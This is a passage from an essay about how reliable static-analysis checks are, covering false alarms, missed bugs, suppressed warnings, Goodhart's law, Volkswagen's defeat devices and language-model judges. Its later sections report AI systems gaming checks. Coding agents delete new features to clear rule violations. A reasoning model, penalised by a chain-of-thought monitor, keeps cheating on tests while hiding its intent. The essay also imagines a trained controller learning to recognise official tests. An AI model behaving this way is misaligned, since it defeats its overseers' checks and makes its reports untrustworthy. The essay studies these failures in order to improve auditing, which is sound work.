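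Google's limit on effective false positives depends on what a warning interrupts. A check that stops code from compiling must have none, and the team fixes every existing case in the codebase before turning it on. A check that comments during code review may have up to 10 per cent. Sadowski and colleagues say in a footnote that Sadowski chose this figure "somewhat arbitrarily", but that it seems to suit developers and matches the cutoff at other companies.

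Tricorder, the system that posts these review comments, estimates the rate from clicks. A reviewer can click "Please fix", the author can apply a suggested correction, and either can click "Not useful". The not-useful rate is:

not useful / (not useful + please fix + apply fix)

Google puts an analyser on probation if its rate reaches 10 per cent and may switch it off if the rate exceeds 25 per cent. The whole system's rate was around 5 per cent in 2014. In a later book chapter, Google reports an overall rate of effective false positives just below 5 per cent.

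The definition counts warnings that developers read and ignore, but the click-based formula leaves them out. On an average day, Tricorder produced 93,000 findings and received 716 "Please fix" and 48 "Not useful" clicks. Most findings concerned unchanged lines, which the review tool hides by default, and many developers fix a problem without clicking anything. The true rate of effective false positives could therefore be well above or below 5 per cent.

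Ljungberg, Åkerman and colleagues (2021), in *Case Study on Data-driven Deployment of Program Analysis*, tried Google's approach at a company with more than 3,000 employees. Over eight weeks, their system posted 20,834 comments on 485 changes. Users marked 571 comments as not useful and 292 as resolved. The team set a 5 per cent limit on the share of all published comments marked not useful, and the actual share was 2.7 per cent. A formula like Google's gives a rate of 66 per cent, which would have put the whole system far over the limit. Neither figure is much evidence about the roughly 96 per cent of comments that received neither mark. Two users made about half of the "not useful" clicks, so a team that tunes a checker by clicks may be relying on the opinions of very few people.

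### Coverity's customers

*A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey and colleagues, 2010) describes lessons from about 700 customers of Coverity, which sells a tool that searches for bugs such as memory corruption. When more than 30 per cent of warnings are false, people start to ignore the tool. They then dismiss complicated but correct warnings as false, which lowers their trust further. Coverity aims for less than 20 per cent false warnings in its established checks. These thresholds come from a vendor's experience, and the article gives no data to check them against, but they are of the same order as Google's.

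Some customers confidently rejected correct warnings. One programmer insisted that the C standard allows a program to write one element past the end of an array, which it does not. Bessey and colleagues found that people usually label a warning they don't understand as false rather than investigate it. For many years, Coverity therefore offered no checks for concurrency errors, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. These errors were hard to explain to users, although they were not too difficult to find.

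Interviews with developers point to similar obstacles. In 2013, Brittany Johnson and colleagues asked 20 developers why they did not use static analysis to find bugs. The *Tricorder* paper cites this study as part of its evidence that false alarms, confusing output and poor integration with daily work discourage developers from using these tools. Twenty interviews can't show how common each obstacle is, but Sadowski and colleagues say that many of the conclusions match their own experience at Google.

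### The same analysis at a different time

A low rate of false alarms is not enough to make people act. Facebook's tool Infer looks for crashes and other errors by following values through many functions. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano and colleagues, 2019) reports that Infer at first ran every night over the company's whole Android codebase. The Infer team read the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, even though the team thought fewer than 20 per cent of the warnings were false.

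The team then ran the same analysis on each change when a developer submitted it for review, and developers fixed over 70 per cent of the reported issues. They explained that a warning about old code forced them to stop what they were doing and recall a different problem. It might also concern code they had never worked on, or code whose author had left the company. During review, they were already thinking about the code being checked.

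The comparison is striking, but developers did not see the same warnings in both cases. The nightly run covered all existing code, while the review comments by default covered only issues the change introduced. Bugs in old code are also less likely to matter, because they have survived testing and use. In a survey at Google, developers considered 74 per cent of the issues that stopped their code from compiling to be real problems, but only 21 per cent of those in code already in the codebase. Sadowski and colleagues attribute this difference to the same survivor effect.

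Ljungberg and colleagues' results help separate timing from relevance, because their system showed all its comments during review. Developers fixed the issues raised in an estimated 28.9 per cent of comments on lines they had changed and 5.0 per cent of those on other lines. One developer agreed with every comment on a change but ignored them all because they concerned code outside it. A well-timed warning therefore seems to help much less if it is about somebody else's work.

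### 27 bugs out of 594

The companies write more about false alarms than about missed faults, and so do researchers. Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022) note in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code* that many papers address false positives, while false negatives are less studied. One reason is that people who get false alarms can complain about them, whereas faults that no one has found can't be counted.

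Habib and Pradel, in *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (2018), avoided this problem by starting from known bugs. They took 594 bugs that developers had fixed in 15 Java projects and ran three tools on the faulty versions: Google's Error Prone, Facebook's Infer, and SpotBugs, the successor to FindBugs. The tools gave 5,247 warnings. The researchers kept a warning if it concerned a line the developers had changed to fix the bug, or if it disappeared after the fix. They then read the 153 remaining warnings to check whether each was about the bug.

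This last step was necessary because a warning can be in the right place by coincidence. In one case, a multiplication function mishandled certain numbers, but a tool flagged it only because it lacked an optional label. In contrast, when a date function ignored the time zone it was given, the warning described that mistake, so it counted as a detection.

Together, the three tools detected 27 of the 594 bugs, or 4.5 per cent. In 23 of the 27 cases, only one of the tools found the bug, so using several tools helps, though not by much here. An earlier study by Thung and colleagues reported detection rates of 50 to 95 per cent, but it counted any warning on a faulty line as a detection, and one of its tools flagged up to 57 per cent of all lines.

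Habib and Pradel examined a random sample of 20 missed bugs and found that 14 were specific to the application. In one, a programmer had forgotten a special case in an algorithm. Such a bug matches no general pattern, and a reader who doesn't know what the code is for may be unable to tell that it is wrong.

All 594 bugs had reached the projects' code before somebody noticed and fixed them, so the collection leaves out mistakes that a compiler, a test or a linter caught earlier. If some of the programmers already used such tools, the study would underestimate how many mistakes the tools can catch. Later work on security flaws had a similar result, however. *Automatic Static Bug Detection for Machine Learning Libraries* (2023) summarises a test in which the tools did well on artificial bugs but missed a high percentage of real, publicly recorded vulnerabilities from 27 projects.

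### Recall depends on the list of faults

The result of 4.5 per cent is compatible with the recall of 88 per cent that Mahmoudi and colleagues measured for their machine-learning linter, because the two studies used different kinds of bug list. Mahmoudi and colleagues' list contained only cases of the 22 patterns that their linter looks for. Habib and Pradel's list contained whatever bugs the developers had fixed, most of which matched none of the tools' patterns.

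Facebook's security tool Zoncolan traces untrusted input to sensitive parts of the website's code. In its first two years or so, Facebook learned of only about 11 flaws in Zoncolan's categories that the tool had missed. Yet Zoncolan detected 43.3 per cent of the severe security bugs, and the rest were found in other ways, such as manual reviews and reports from outsiders. The count of 11 is a minimum, because it includes only flaws that somebody eventually found.

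A checker with low recall, such as one that prevents 27 bugs out of 594, can easily be worth using if it runs in a few minutes and gives few false alarms. Simple rules also sometimes catch serious faults. In 2014, a bug known as "goto fail" made a widely used security library accept invalid certificates. According to Sadowski and colleagues, Google's C++ linter would have caught it with a rule that `if` statements need braces.

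Dropping other checks because a linter is in place would be a mistake. *Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests* (2017) found that the tools detected only some of the kinds of defect that a human review can find, while tests found completely different kinds. A linter can catch more if people write more rules, though. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (2023) describes a study by Mehrpour and LaToza, who turned problems from manual code reviews into rules. They estimate that static analysis might be able to detect up to three-quarters of all defects. That estimate is of what rules could express, and somebody still has to think of each rule, write it and keep its false alarms down.

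### A linter for whole machine-learning projects

The evidence so far comes from companies with large codebases and compulsory code review. Machine-learning teams often work differently. In *Project smells*, van Oort, Cruz and colleagues (2022) asked some of these teams what they thought of their linter, mllint. It checks a project's practices in five categories: version control, software dependencies, automated builds, code quality and testing. It scores the project on each rule from 0 to 100 per cent, usually with advice on how to improve.

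To choose the rules, the researchers rated recommended practices by how reliably a program could check them from a project's files. They considered it feasible to check whether input data is complete and balanced. A program can easily detect a configuration for automated builds and tests, but judging whether the configuration is suitable is difficult. They rated "Establish Responsible AI Values" as impossible to check because nothing in the files shows whether an organisation has done it.

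In a study of mllint reports for eight projects at the bank ING, all eight projects used Git to track their code, but none used DVC, the tool that mllint recommends for tracking versions of data. Some teams stored their data on shared file systems that tracked versions to some extent, and one engineer had tried DVC and found that it added work. The rule correctly detected that DVC was missing, but its result could not establish whether a team had lost control of its data.

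In a survey, 22 users of mllint rated the importance of its rules for a proof of concept, which only has to show that an idea works, and for a project ready for production. The average ratings were:

| Practice | Proof of concept | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Using Git | Very important | Absolutely essential |
| Tracking data with DVC | Slightly important | Very important |
| Using a proper dependency manager | Very important | Absolutely essential |
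| Automated builds and tests on each change | Moderately important | Very important |
| Running code linters | Moderately important | Very important |
| Having automated tests | Moderately important | Very important |

Respondents complained that linters produce too many false or trivial warnings and take too long to configure. At ING, the example project and the projects in or near production used linters, while the other proofs of concept did not. Van Oort and colleagues consider this a missed opportunity, since a linter can find a typing error before it ruins an hours-long run. They recommend tools that adjust their rules to a project's stage. The sample was small, and most respondents were experienced engineers, so the survey is weak evidence about data scientists with less training in software.

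### What changes for AI pipelines

The share of faulty items varies greatly between parts of an AI pipeline, and precision varies with it. Yang and colleagues found data leakage in 40 of 100 public notebooks. If 40 per cent of items are faulty, the first checker in the example above, with its 5 per cent false-alarm rate, has a precision of 91 per cent. But perhaps only one model file in 10,000 contains malicious code. A checker that wrongly flags just 0.5 per cent of harmless files would then give about 50 false alarms for at most one correct warning. A false-alarm rate that works for notebooks may therefore not work for model files.

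Missed faults can also be more expensive in AI training. Google can tolerate some missed bugs in its online services because it can fix them quickly and cheaply. A fault in a training run may mean starting again, as the Apertus team had to do with its smaller model. If investigating a warning takes $100 of an engineer's time and the fault would waste a $1 million training run, investigating is worthwhile when the warning has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. By this calculation, Google's 10 per cent limit would be far too strict for a check before an expensive run. However, this holds only if the engineer investigates the thousandth warning as carefully as the first, which seems unlikely given Coverity's experience. A short list of checks that someone must complete before a large run is probably more realistic than a tool that gives thousands of weak warnings.

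AI training may also lack code review, where Google and Facebook had their best results. Every change to Google's main codebase needs a reviewer, but a researcher can edit a notebook and start a training run without showing anyone the code. Warnings would then have to appear somewhere else that the researcher can't easily overlook, such as in the program that starts the run.

Coding agents may change the third premise more than any of this. In the OpenAI product that Lopopolo described, Codex writes the code and custom linters check it. An agent can work through every warning, so false alarms use up computing time instead of a developer's patience. But false alarms could still do harm because, as Google points out, fixing a warning can introduce a bug. The field studies from Google, Coverity and Facebook are about people, and it is unclear how far their thresholds apply to agents.

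### What developers and auditors need

A developer mostly experiences a checker through its warnings and so has good reason to want few false ones. An auditor who receives a clean report has no warnings to look at and needs to know how many faults the checker may have missed. Most checkers involve a trade-off between these two aims. The following table returns to the 10,000 changes with 100 faults and compares two invented settings of one tool:

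| | Cautious setting | Sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 50% | 95% |
| Sound changes wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 10% |
| Correct warnings | 50 | 95 |
| False warnings | about 50 | 990 |
| Precision | 50% | 9% |
| Faults missed | 50 | 5 |

Most developers would prefer the cautious setting, and many would stop reading the warnings from the sensitive one. But if developers did deal with every warning, both settings would produce the same clean report, although 50 faults would remain under the cautious setting and 5 under the sensitive one. An auditor who sees only the report can't tell which setting produced it.

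Companies often reduce false alarms by turning checks off. Google disables analysers that annoy developers, and Coverity left out concurrency checks for years. Ljungberg and colleagues switched off 20 categories of warning in eight weeks, 16 of them because of "not useful" clicks. These decisions may all have made sense for the developers, but each one narrows what a clean report covers. If a company tells an auditor that its code passed static analysis, the auditor might reasonably assume that the analysis checked for concurrency errors.

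Managers can also have a reason to keep an old version of a tool. Bessey and colleagues describe a company where version 2.4 of Coverity's tool found about 2,400 errors, and developers fixed roughly half. After an upgrade to version 3.6, the tool reported 3,600. The manager was furious because the upgrade seemed to have undone the team's work. Some companies never upgrade. Others refuse to upgrade shortly before a release, a policy Bessey and colleagues saw most often at companies that use the tool to decide whether software is ready to release. A falling number of warnings can therefore mean that the code is improving or that nobody has updated the checker.

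A checker can also stop finding faults without anyone noticing. An error in Coverity's early research tool made it ignore most uses of arrays for more than nine months. If the error had produced hundreds of false alarms instead, somebody would probably have noticed on the first day.

Facebook's use of Zoncolan shows that one tool can serve both groups. Security engineers can see every alarm in the codebase and filter them themselves. Other developers see only alarms about their own changes, from about a third of the categories, chosen after extensive testing. Even so, the alarms shown to developers during review led them to prevent 211 severe issues in six months, compared with 122 that security engineers found in the full list. An auditor of an AI pipeline could ask for similar access, including the unfiltered results, the tool's version and a list of the rules the company has turned off.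 Auditors also have limited time, so they would need a way to rank the results.

An auditor could also measure recall directly by planting faults and counting how many the checker reports. Some of Coverity's potential customers did this before buying the tool. For a training pipeline, an auditor might add examples from the test set to a copy of the training data, or remove a file from the list of datasets. This may overestimate recall, since static tools have done better on artificial bugs than on real ones. But if a checker misses many planted faults, the auditor has good reason to distrust its clean reports.

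## Passing a check without meeting its purpose

A developer can make a warning disappear without fixing the problem behind it, so a clean report can mislead even when the checker has no faults. The fourth premise of the case for transfer is that work meeting a rule also meets the rule's purpose, even when someone is under pressure to pass.

### One warning, four responses

This script loads the training files on a list and skips any file that causes an error:

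```python
for path in manifest:
    try:
        texts.append(load(path))
    except Exception:
        pass
```

Pylint warns about `except Exception` because the clause catches every kind of error, including ones the programmer did not foresee. The rule is meant to keep faults visible. Here, a whole dataset could be missing and the run would still start normally, as Apertus's discarded run did.

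People use the word "gaming" for several responses to such a warning, and it doesn't fit all of them. One response is a justified suppression:

```python
    except Exception:  # pylint: disable=broad-exception-caught
        failed.append(path)    # list every failure, then stop
if failed:
    raise RuntimeError(failed)
```

The comment tells Pylint to ignore the line. The code still breaks the rule, but it serves the rule's purpose, since the run stops and names every file that failed. A careless suppression uses the same comment and leaves the fault in place:

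```python
    except Exception:  # pylint: disable=broad-exception-caught
        pass
```

A cosmetic rewrite needs no comment:

```python
    except OSError:
        pass
```

The code now names a specific error, so Pylint doesn't flag it. But the script still skips missing files, because Python treats a missing file as a kind of `OSError`. An auditor can search for suppression comments, whereas a rewrite like this looks like ordinary code.

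For an example of deliberate deception, suppose the team adds a check that compares the number of texts with the number of files on the list. A programmer who knows that files are missing writes:

```python
    except OSError:
        texts.append("")       # one entry for every file
```

The numbers now match, but the data is still incomplete. This is deception because the programmer knew about the missing files and wanted the check to pass anyway. Another programmer could write the same line believing that an empty text is a sensible placeholder. A linter can flag the line, but it can't determine whether the programmer meant to deceive.

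### How suppressions accumulate

Suppression comments are the easiest of these responses to count. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found 7,357 in 46 popular Python projects that use Pylint, or about 1.1 per 1,000 lines of code. Fourteen projects had none, and one had 3,200. Overly broad exceptions, as in the example above, accounted for 18.4 per cent. The count excludes rules that projects turn off in their configuration files, as 26 of the 46 do.

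Many of the commits (recorded changes) gave no reason for a suppression. The researchers read the code and any related discussion for one set of 113 suppressions and could explain 77. After adding replies from developers, they sorted 206 suppressed Python warnings by reason. Sixty-three were false alarms. In another 100 cases, the developers understood the warning but chose not to act on it, usually because the project had its own coding conventions. In 26 of these 100 cases, they considered the fix too much work for too little benefit.

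In *Quieting the Static*, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) studied 1,425 Java projects that use FindBugs or its successor. Of these, 168 suppressed warnings through filter files and 91 through annotations in the code. In samples they classified by hand, only 4 to 5 per cent of suppressions covered false positives. About 27 per cent of the filter entries and 34 per cent of the annotations covered correct warnings that developers had left unfixed. Most of the rest covered code that matched the tool's pattern but didn't need changing, such as test code. Hu and colleagues might have called some of those warnings false alarms, so the two studies' findings probably differ less than their figures suggest.

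In the ten projects that Hu and colleagues studied in detail, 952 of 1,873 suppressions (50.8 per cent) no longer hid any warning. Sometimes a developer had fixed the code but left the suppression comment in place. In 99 cases, the comment used a name for the broad-exception rule that Pylint had since changed. An auditor who used the number of suppressions to estimate the number of hidden faults would therefore greatly overestimate it.

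Old suppressions can still do harm by hiding new warnings. The researchers traced 1,537 suppressions over time and found 59 that may have done this unintentionally. In one file, a comment on line 15 at first hid 3 warnings and later hid 56 more, all at least 264 lines further down. In 36 of the 59 cases, the person whose change produced the new warnings was not the one who added the suppression.

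The same thing happens with rules that alert security staff to suspicious activity on running computers. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examined nine years of changes to a public collection of such rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7 per cent of exclusions were still in force after three years. The paper's explanation, which seems to apply to linters too, is that people dealing with a false alarm have a reason to add an exclusion, but nobody has the job of removing it later.

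Pylint can report useless suppressions, although the option is off by default, and Java's developers were discussing a similar compiler warning in *Add lint warnings for unnecessary warning suppression* (Joelsson, 2025). Microsoft (2025) improved how its C++ analyser tracks suppressions and the reasons for them. The linter thai-lint goes further and reports any suppression without a written justification, according to its page on the *lazy ignores linter*. But a developer in a hurry can satisfy that rule by writing "not relevant here".

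### What coding agents do with a warning

The same thai-lint page describes unexplained suppressions as a common habit of AI coding assistants, but gives no figures. Developers can build agents that suppress warnings carefully. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that judges whether each warning is correct, then fixes the code if it is and suppresses the warning if it isn't. The agent is told to prefer a comment that suppresses the warning on a single line, because a wider suppression could hide future warnings. The agents in *AgenticTyper* (2026) suppress errors that they can't fix without changing what the program does, but they mark real bugs for a person to review.

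Studies of public code give mixed evidence. In TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking, the type `any` makes the checker accept any value. Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026), in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, compared 545 proposed changes by AI agents with 269 by people. The agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per change, compared with 0.24 for the people. But the agents may have had different tasks, and one of them, GitHub Copilot, removed `any` more often than it added it. Hora (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, studied mocks, which replace real components during a test. Agents added mocks in 36 per cent of their commits that changed tests, compared with 26 per cent for other authors. Mocks are often useful, but a test that replaces too much of a program checks little of the real code.

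*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 37,623 changes proposed by five commercial agents with human work. The odds that a change contained a suspicious security pattern were 37 per cent lower for the agents, mainly because they wrote fewer passwords and risky calls such as `eval` into the code.

These comparisons don't show how an agent handles a particular violation. Wynter (2026) tested this in *Fixed or Deleted?* with 25 changes to open-source projects. Each change added a small feature that broke at least one of the project's rules, for instance by making a data module depend on part of the website. Three Claude models each worked on every change five times, for 125 runs per model. In one arrangement, the agent had to review the change and fix any problems. In the others, it received a list of violations from CodeAssure, a checker sold by Wynter's company. The agents could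 not compile the code or run tests.

The agents often removed a violation by deleting the new file that contained it. The table shows the number of runs, out of 125, in which the violation was gone but so was the feature:

| Model | No checker | Checker | Checker that also reports deleted files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

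Without the checker, Fable removed the violation and kept the feature in 45 per cent of runs. If Wynter had counted only violations, the success rate would have been 80 per cent. Reporting deleted files prevented most deletions, but in some Python runs the agent kept the file and deleted the function that broke the rule, along with the validation the function performed.

The agents were not necessarily trying to deceive anyone. Deleting faulty new code is a literal way to "fix any problems", and the instruction did not require them to keep the feature. Fable also deleted the feature in 5 of 25 runs on changes with no planted violation, where it had no warning to silence. Part of the result may therefore be due to a readiness to remove code that looks doubtful.

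### Goodhart's law for lint rules

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Applied to a lint rule, Goodhart's law means that a pass is evidence of quality only while the reasons for passing stay the same. Let s be the share of projects that are sound, a the share of sound projects that pass, and b the share of faulty projects that pass. Then:

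share of passing projects that are sound = sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

If faulty projects pass a check as often as sound ones, the share of sound projects is the same among those that pass as among all projects, so a pass provides no new information. Pressure to pass tends to raise the pass rate of faulty projects, because their developers learn to satisfy the rule.

Suppose 50 of a company's 100 projects handle missing files properly and the other 50 are faulty. While a lint rule for this is optional, 45 of the sound projects and 15 of the faulty ones pass it, so 75 per cent of passing projects are sound, compared with 12.5 per cent of failing ones. The company then makes the rule compulsory. Teams suppress the false alarms in the five sound projects that failed. Of the 35 faulty projects that failed, they fix 20 and silence the warning in the other 15. All 100 projects now pass, and 70 of them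 are sound. The rule has led to 20 more sound projects, but a pass no longer distinguishes a sound project from a faulty one.

The accuracy figures for linters also depend on programmers not writing code to satisfy the linter. Mahmoudi and colleagues measured a recall of 88 per cent for their linter on code whose authors had never tried to satisfy it. If a contract or law required a clean report from the linter, that figure might not hold for code written afterwards.

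### Volkswagen's emissions software

Tests can lose their value in the same way, and Volkswagen's diesel cars show the risk of relying on testing alone. Regulators measure emissions on a dynamometer, which holds a car in place while its wheels turn. The car follows a published speed profile so that independent laboratories can repeat the test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating. Software in the cars recognised the official test and turned off some emission controls when the car was not being tested. With those controls off, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that 11 million of its vehicles worldwide had the software, Scientific American reported.

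Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It* (2017), found the logic by reading the software's code by hand. They collected documentation for the engine computer from car-tuning websites and obtained most of its firmware (built-in software) from Volkswagen's repair portal. A block of code labelled the "acoustic condition" compared the distance the car had covered over time with stored curves, several of which closely matched official test cycles. If a journey departed from all the curves, the engine switched to its normal driving mode, with weaker emission controls.

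The researchers then wrote CurveDiff, a static analyser that finds this block in other firmware and extracts its settings. They ran it on 926 firmware images and found potential defeat devices (mechanisms that weaken emission controls in normal driving) in 406 of them, spanning eight years. They also found a simpler, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X by manual analysis. They found strong evidence that the supplier, Bosch, had written the code for both devices and that the carmakers had enabled it through settings. Someone reading the code would therefore need the settings as well.

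This is a success for static analysis, but the researchers already knew that Volkswagen had cheated and roughly what to look for. CurveDiff searches for one known design, so it can't rule out other kinds of defeat device in the other 520 images. Finding a branch in the code also doesn't settle whether it is illegal, because the law lets a car reduce its emission controls in some situations, for example to protect the engine from damage. After the scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real-world conditions. According to an article from the University of Michigan, about 90 per cent exceeded limits that they had met in the laboratory, but the carmakers claimed that their devices were exempt. Somebody has to judge whether such a claim is justified, as with a suppression comment.

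### If a network had learned to recognise the test

Now suppose a neural network controls the engine. The company trains it to deliver power and save fuel, and penalizes it only for emissions measured in the official test. Training could then produce a controller that runs cleanly in test conditions but not on the road, although nobody wrote or asked for such a rule.

An older case shows how this can happen without a plan to cheat. In the early 1990s, General Motors fixed a stalling problem in some Cadillacs by enriching the fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on. The official test ran with the air conditioning off, so it missed the extra carbon monoxide. Contag and colleagues could describe the defeat devices they analyzed because engineers had written them. The network's firmware would contain only weights and the code that multiplies them, so CurveDiff would find no stored curves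 or branch.

| Check | Volkswagen's written condition | A learned condition |
|---|---|---|
| Official test | The car passes | The car passes |
| Reading the firmware | Finds the branch, if the reader recognises it | Finds no branch |
| Reading the training code | Does not apply | Can show that only emissions in the official test carried a penalty |
| Varied road tests | Show high emissions | Show high emissions, if some tests fall outside what the network treats as a test |

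Road tests would be the best way to detect the learned condition. *Catching Defeat Devices* (Bernard, German and colleagues, 2019) proposes systematic vehicle testing to identify suspicious emission controls, which doesn't depend on how the software works. But road tests can't cover every journey, so reading the training code would also help. If the code shows that the penalty applied only during the official test, an auditor knows that training didn't reward the network for running cleanly in other conditions and can concentrate the road tests on those. If the penalty applied everywhere, the auditor has one less reason for suspicion, but still doesn't know what the network learned.

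### Training against a monitor

With ordinary software, a person sees a warning and decides how to respond. In reinforcement learning, a developer can make the check part of the reward. Training then optimises the model to pass the check, and no suppression comment or commit records how the warnings disappeared.

Suppose a monitor lowers the reward whenever it flags an attempt as cheating, and it never raises a false alarm. If the model cheats in 40 per cent of attempts and the monitor flags 90 per cent of those, the penalty applies to 36 per cent of all attempts. Training could cut this to 3.6 per cent by reducing cheating to 4 per cent of attempts, with the monitor still catching 90 per cent of it. But the penalty rate would fall just as far if the model kept cheating in 40 per cent of attempts and the monitor caught only 9 per cent of them, so an auditor couldn't tell from the flags alone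 which had happened.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gave early evidence that something like the second outcome happens in practice. OpenAI was training a model of the same class as o1 and o3-mini on coding tasks, in which it had to make a partly finished program pass all its tests. GPT-4o monitored the model for attempts to subvert the tests. The monitor was far more effective when it could read the model's written reasoning as well as its actions, because the model often stated plainly that it intended to cheat. During training, the model discovered two ways of cheating that worked in nearly all the tasks, and OpenAI fixed the bugs that allowed them.

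In a further experiment, OpenAI lowered the reward whenever the monitor flagged the model's reasoning, and compared this model with one trained without the penalty. The penalised model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less often overall, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. In one example, the unpenalised model wrote that it would skip all the tests, then did so. The penalised model wrote about possible causes of the failure, then replaced a test's only comparison with a line that did nothing.

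In this experiment, the monitor saw only the model's reasoning, so the result doesn't show that the model could also have hidden its actions. OpenAI nevertheless advised developers not to apply strong pressure to written reasoning, though some did so by accident in 2026. A simple lint rule that flags tests without a comparison would have caught the example above. But if a developer added that rule to the reward, the model might learn to write comparisons that are always true.

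### Checks kept out of training

Developers could respond by keeping some checks out of training, so that the model has no incentive to satisfy them without meeting their purpose. OpenAI's experiment gives this approach some support. While the monitor only observed, the model kept stating its plans openly, so the monitor remained useful. The road tests after the Volkswagen scandal are also good evidence. Carmakers had designed their cars to pass the laboratory test, but about nine out of ten car models had high emissions on the road.

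But keeping a check out of the reward doesn't stop people from using its results. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags. That version may be the most honest, or it may be the one whose cheating the monitor is worst at detecting. This is the same problem as multi-test leakage, where a developer picks the best of several models by their test scores. Choosing among 20 versions puts much less pressure on a check than using it in every training step, so the check should stay useful for longer. The pressure grows if staff change the training method after each bad result and try again.

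A separate check can also share a weakness with the check the model had to satisfy. Wynter scored the agents' work with a program they never saw. Like CodeAssure, it looked for missing or emptied files. It accepted 350 repairs from the runs that used CodeAssure with the deletion check, but 35 failed a later inspection that compiled most of the code and looked for missing features. Eight of the failures were Python repairs that kept the file but removed what the feature did. These agents were responding to feedback, not training on it, but a hidden check like this one would also miss the same failures after training.

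An auditor who relies on a hidden check therefore needs to know how the company used it. A linter can search the reward code for calls to the check, provided the auditor has the code that ran. To find out whether staff looked at the results before choosing which version to release, the auditor needs company records and staff interviews.

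## Checks in which a language model is the judge

Some requirements are too vague for a lint rule. No pattern in a file shows whether a job has a clear name or whether a training task rewards the right behaviour. A language model can read the file and give an opinion, and developers now use this method to check code, settings and training tasks. The fifth premise of the case for transfer is that the same input gets the same verdict every time, which is normally true of a linter but often not of a language model.

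### What a programmer can dispute

Suppose Pylint flags `except Exception` in a training script and the programmer disagrees. The rule's text is public, and Pylint applies it by a fixed procedure, so anyone who checks the script with the same version and settings gets the same warning. The warning identifies a line, so the programmer can argue that the line doesn't break the rule or that the rule should be waived in this case. If a bug in Pylint caused the warning, other people can reproduce it and Pylint's developers can fix the bug.

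Suppose a language model applies the instruction "Do not hide errors" to the same script. The instruction is also a fixed text, and the model can name the line that breaks it. But the model reaches its verdict through a calculation with billions of weights, which nobody can read to find the step that went wrong. The model can explain its verdict, though the explanation may leave out the real reason. Anthropic writes in its report on Claude Mythos Preview that it has little confidence that any leading model's written reasoning fully shows how the model reasons. The programmer can still dispute the verdict, but if a reviewer agrees that it is wrong, the checker has no faulty line of code to correct, and rewording the instruction may change other verdicts too.

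### Asking the same question fifty times

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the most likely token. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times per pair, at the default temperature of 1. On average, 13.6 per cent of a model's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same pair. The verdict never changed for about a third of the questions. For one question, 56 per cent of the verdicts differed from the most common one, which was possible because the models could also declare a tie.

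The test was hard because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality. The order of the two answers also varied between runs, so some of the changes in verdict may come from a preference for whichever answer came first. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it, perhaps because of rounding and the way the provider groups requests. In earlier studies cited in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), repeated runs gave the same verdict more than 95 per cent of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70 per cent at temperature 1.

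Unstable verdicts are a particular problem when a file must pass the check before it can proceed. If a judge wrongly passes a given faulty file 14 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, a developer who submits the file five times has a 53 per cent chance of at least one pass. The company could store the first verdict and reuse it for identical files, but the developer could get a new verdict by changing a comment and resubmitting.

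A majority vote over several runs makes the verdict more stable. In Yagubyan's data, an average of 11 runs was enough for a 95 per cent chance of matching the majority verdict of all 50. However, rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested, and voting can't determine which wording is right.

A judge can also be consistently wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models scored the same responses three times each. One gave identical scores in 97.3 per cent of cases and the other in 92.3 per cent, but the more consistent model agreed less well with human ratings. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that, in essay marking, the temperature setting caused much of the variation between runs but hardly affected how harshly each model marked. Averaging many runs therefore makes a score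 more precise but doesn't remove its bias.

### Thirty criteria and four models

GitHub Actions is a service that builds, tests and releases software by following a workflow file. Existing linters for these files mostly check their syntax. In *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?*, Abrokwah and Ghaleb (2026) tried to check whether workflows also follow the advice in GitHub's documentation. They collected statements with words such as "must", "should" and "avoid" and turned them into 30 criteria. Four open-weight models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, then applied the criteria to 95 workflows from Java projects, answering "yes", "no" or "not applicable" at temperature 0.

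The criteria vary widely in how much judgment they need. One requires projects to pin third-party actions (reusable steps written by others) to a specific version, which a lint rule can check. Another requires the workflow to follow "security and maintainability best practices", which someone would have to define before writing a rule to check it.

All four models agreed on 27 per cent of the 2,850 checks, and three of the four agreed on another 39 per cent. On the remaining 35 per cent, they split evenly or gave all three possible answers. The reported agreement rates for individual models are higher, ranging from 61 per cent for Llama 3.1 to 90 per cent for Gemma 3, with an average of 73 per cent. The counts give the same average if each model is compared with the most common answer, taking one side in a tie. This method raises the agreement rates because each model's own answer helps determine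 the most common answer. Based on the same counts, two models picked at random would agree on only 52 to 58 per cent of the checks.

Many disagreements were about whether a criterion applied at all. Some models reported that a workflow failed to validate its inputs when it took none. Some also flagged missing version pins for workflows stored in the project itself, where pinning is impossible. The models agreed most about modularity and least about permissions, which matter a great deal for security.

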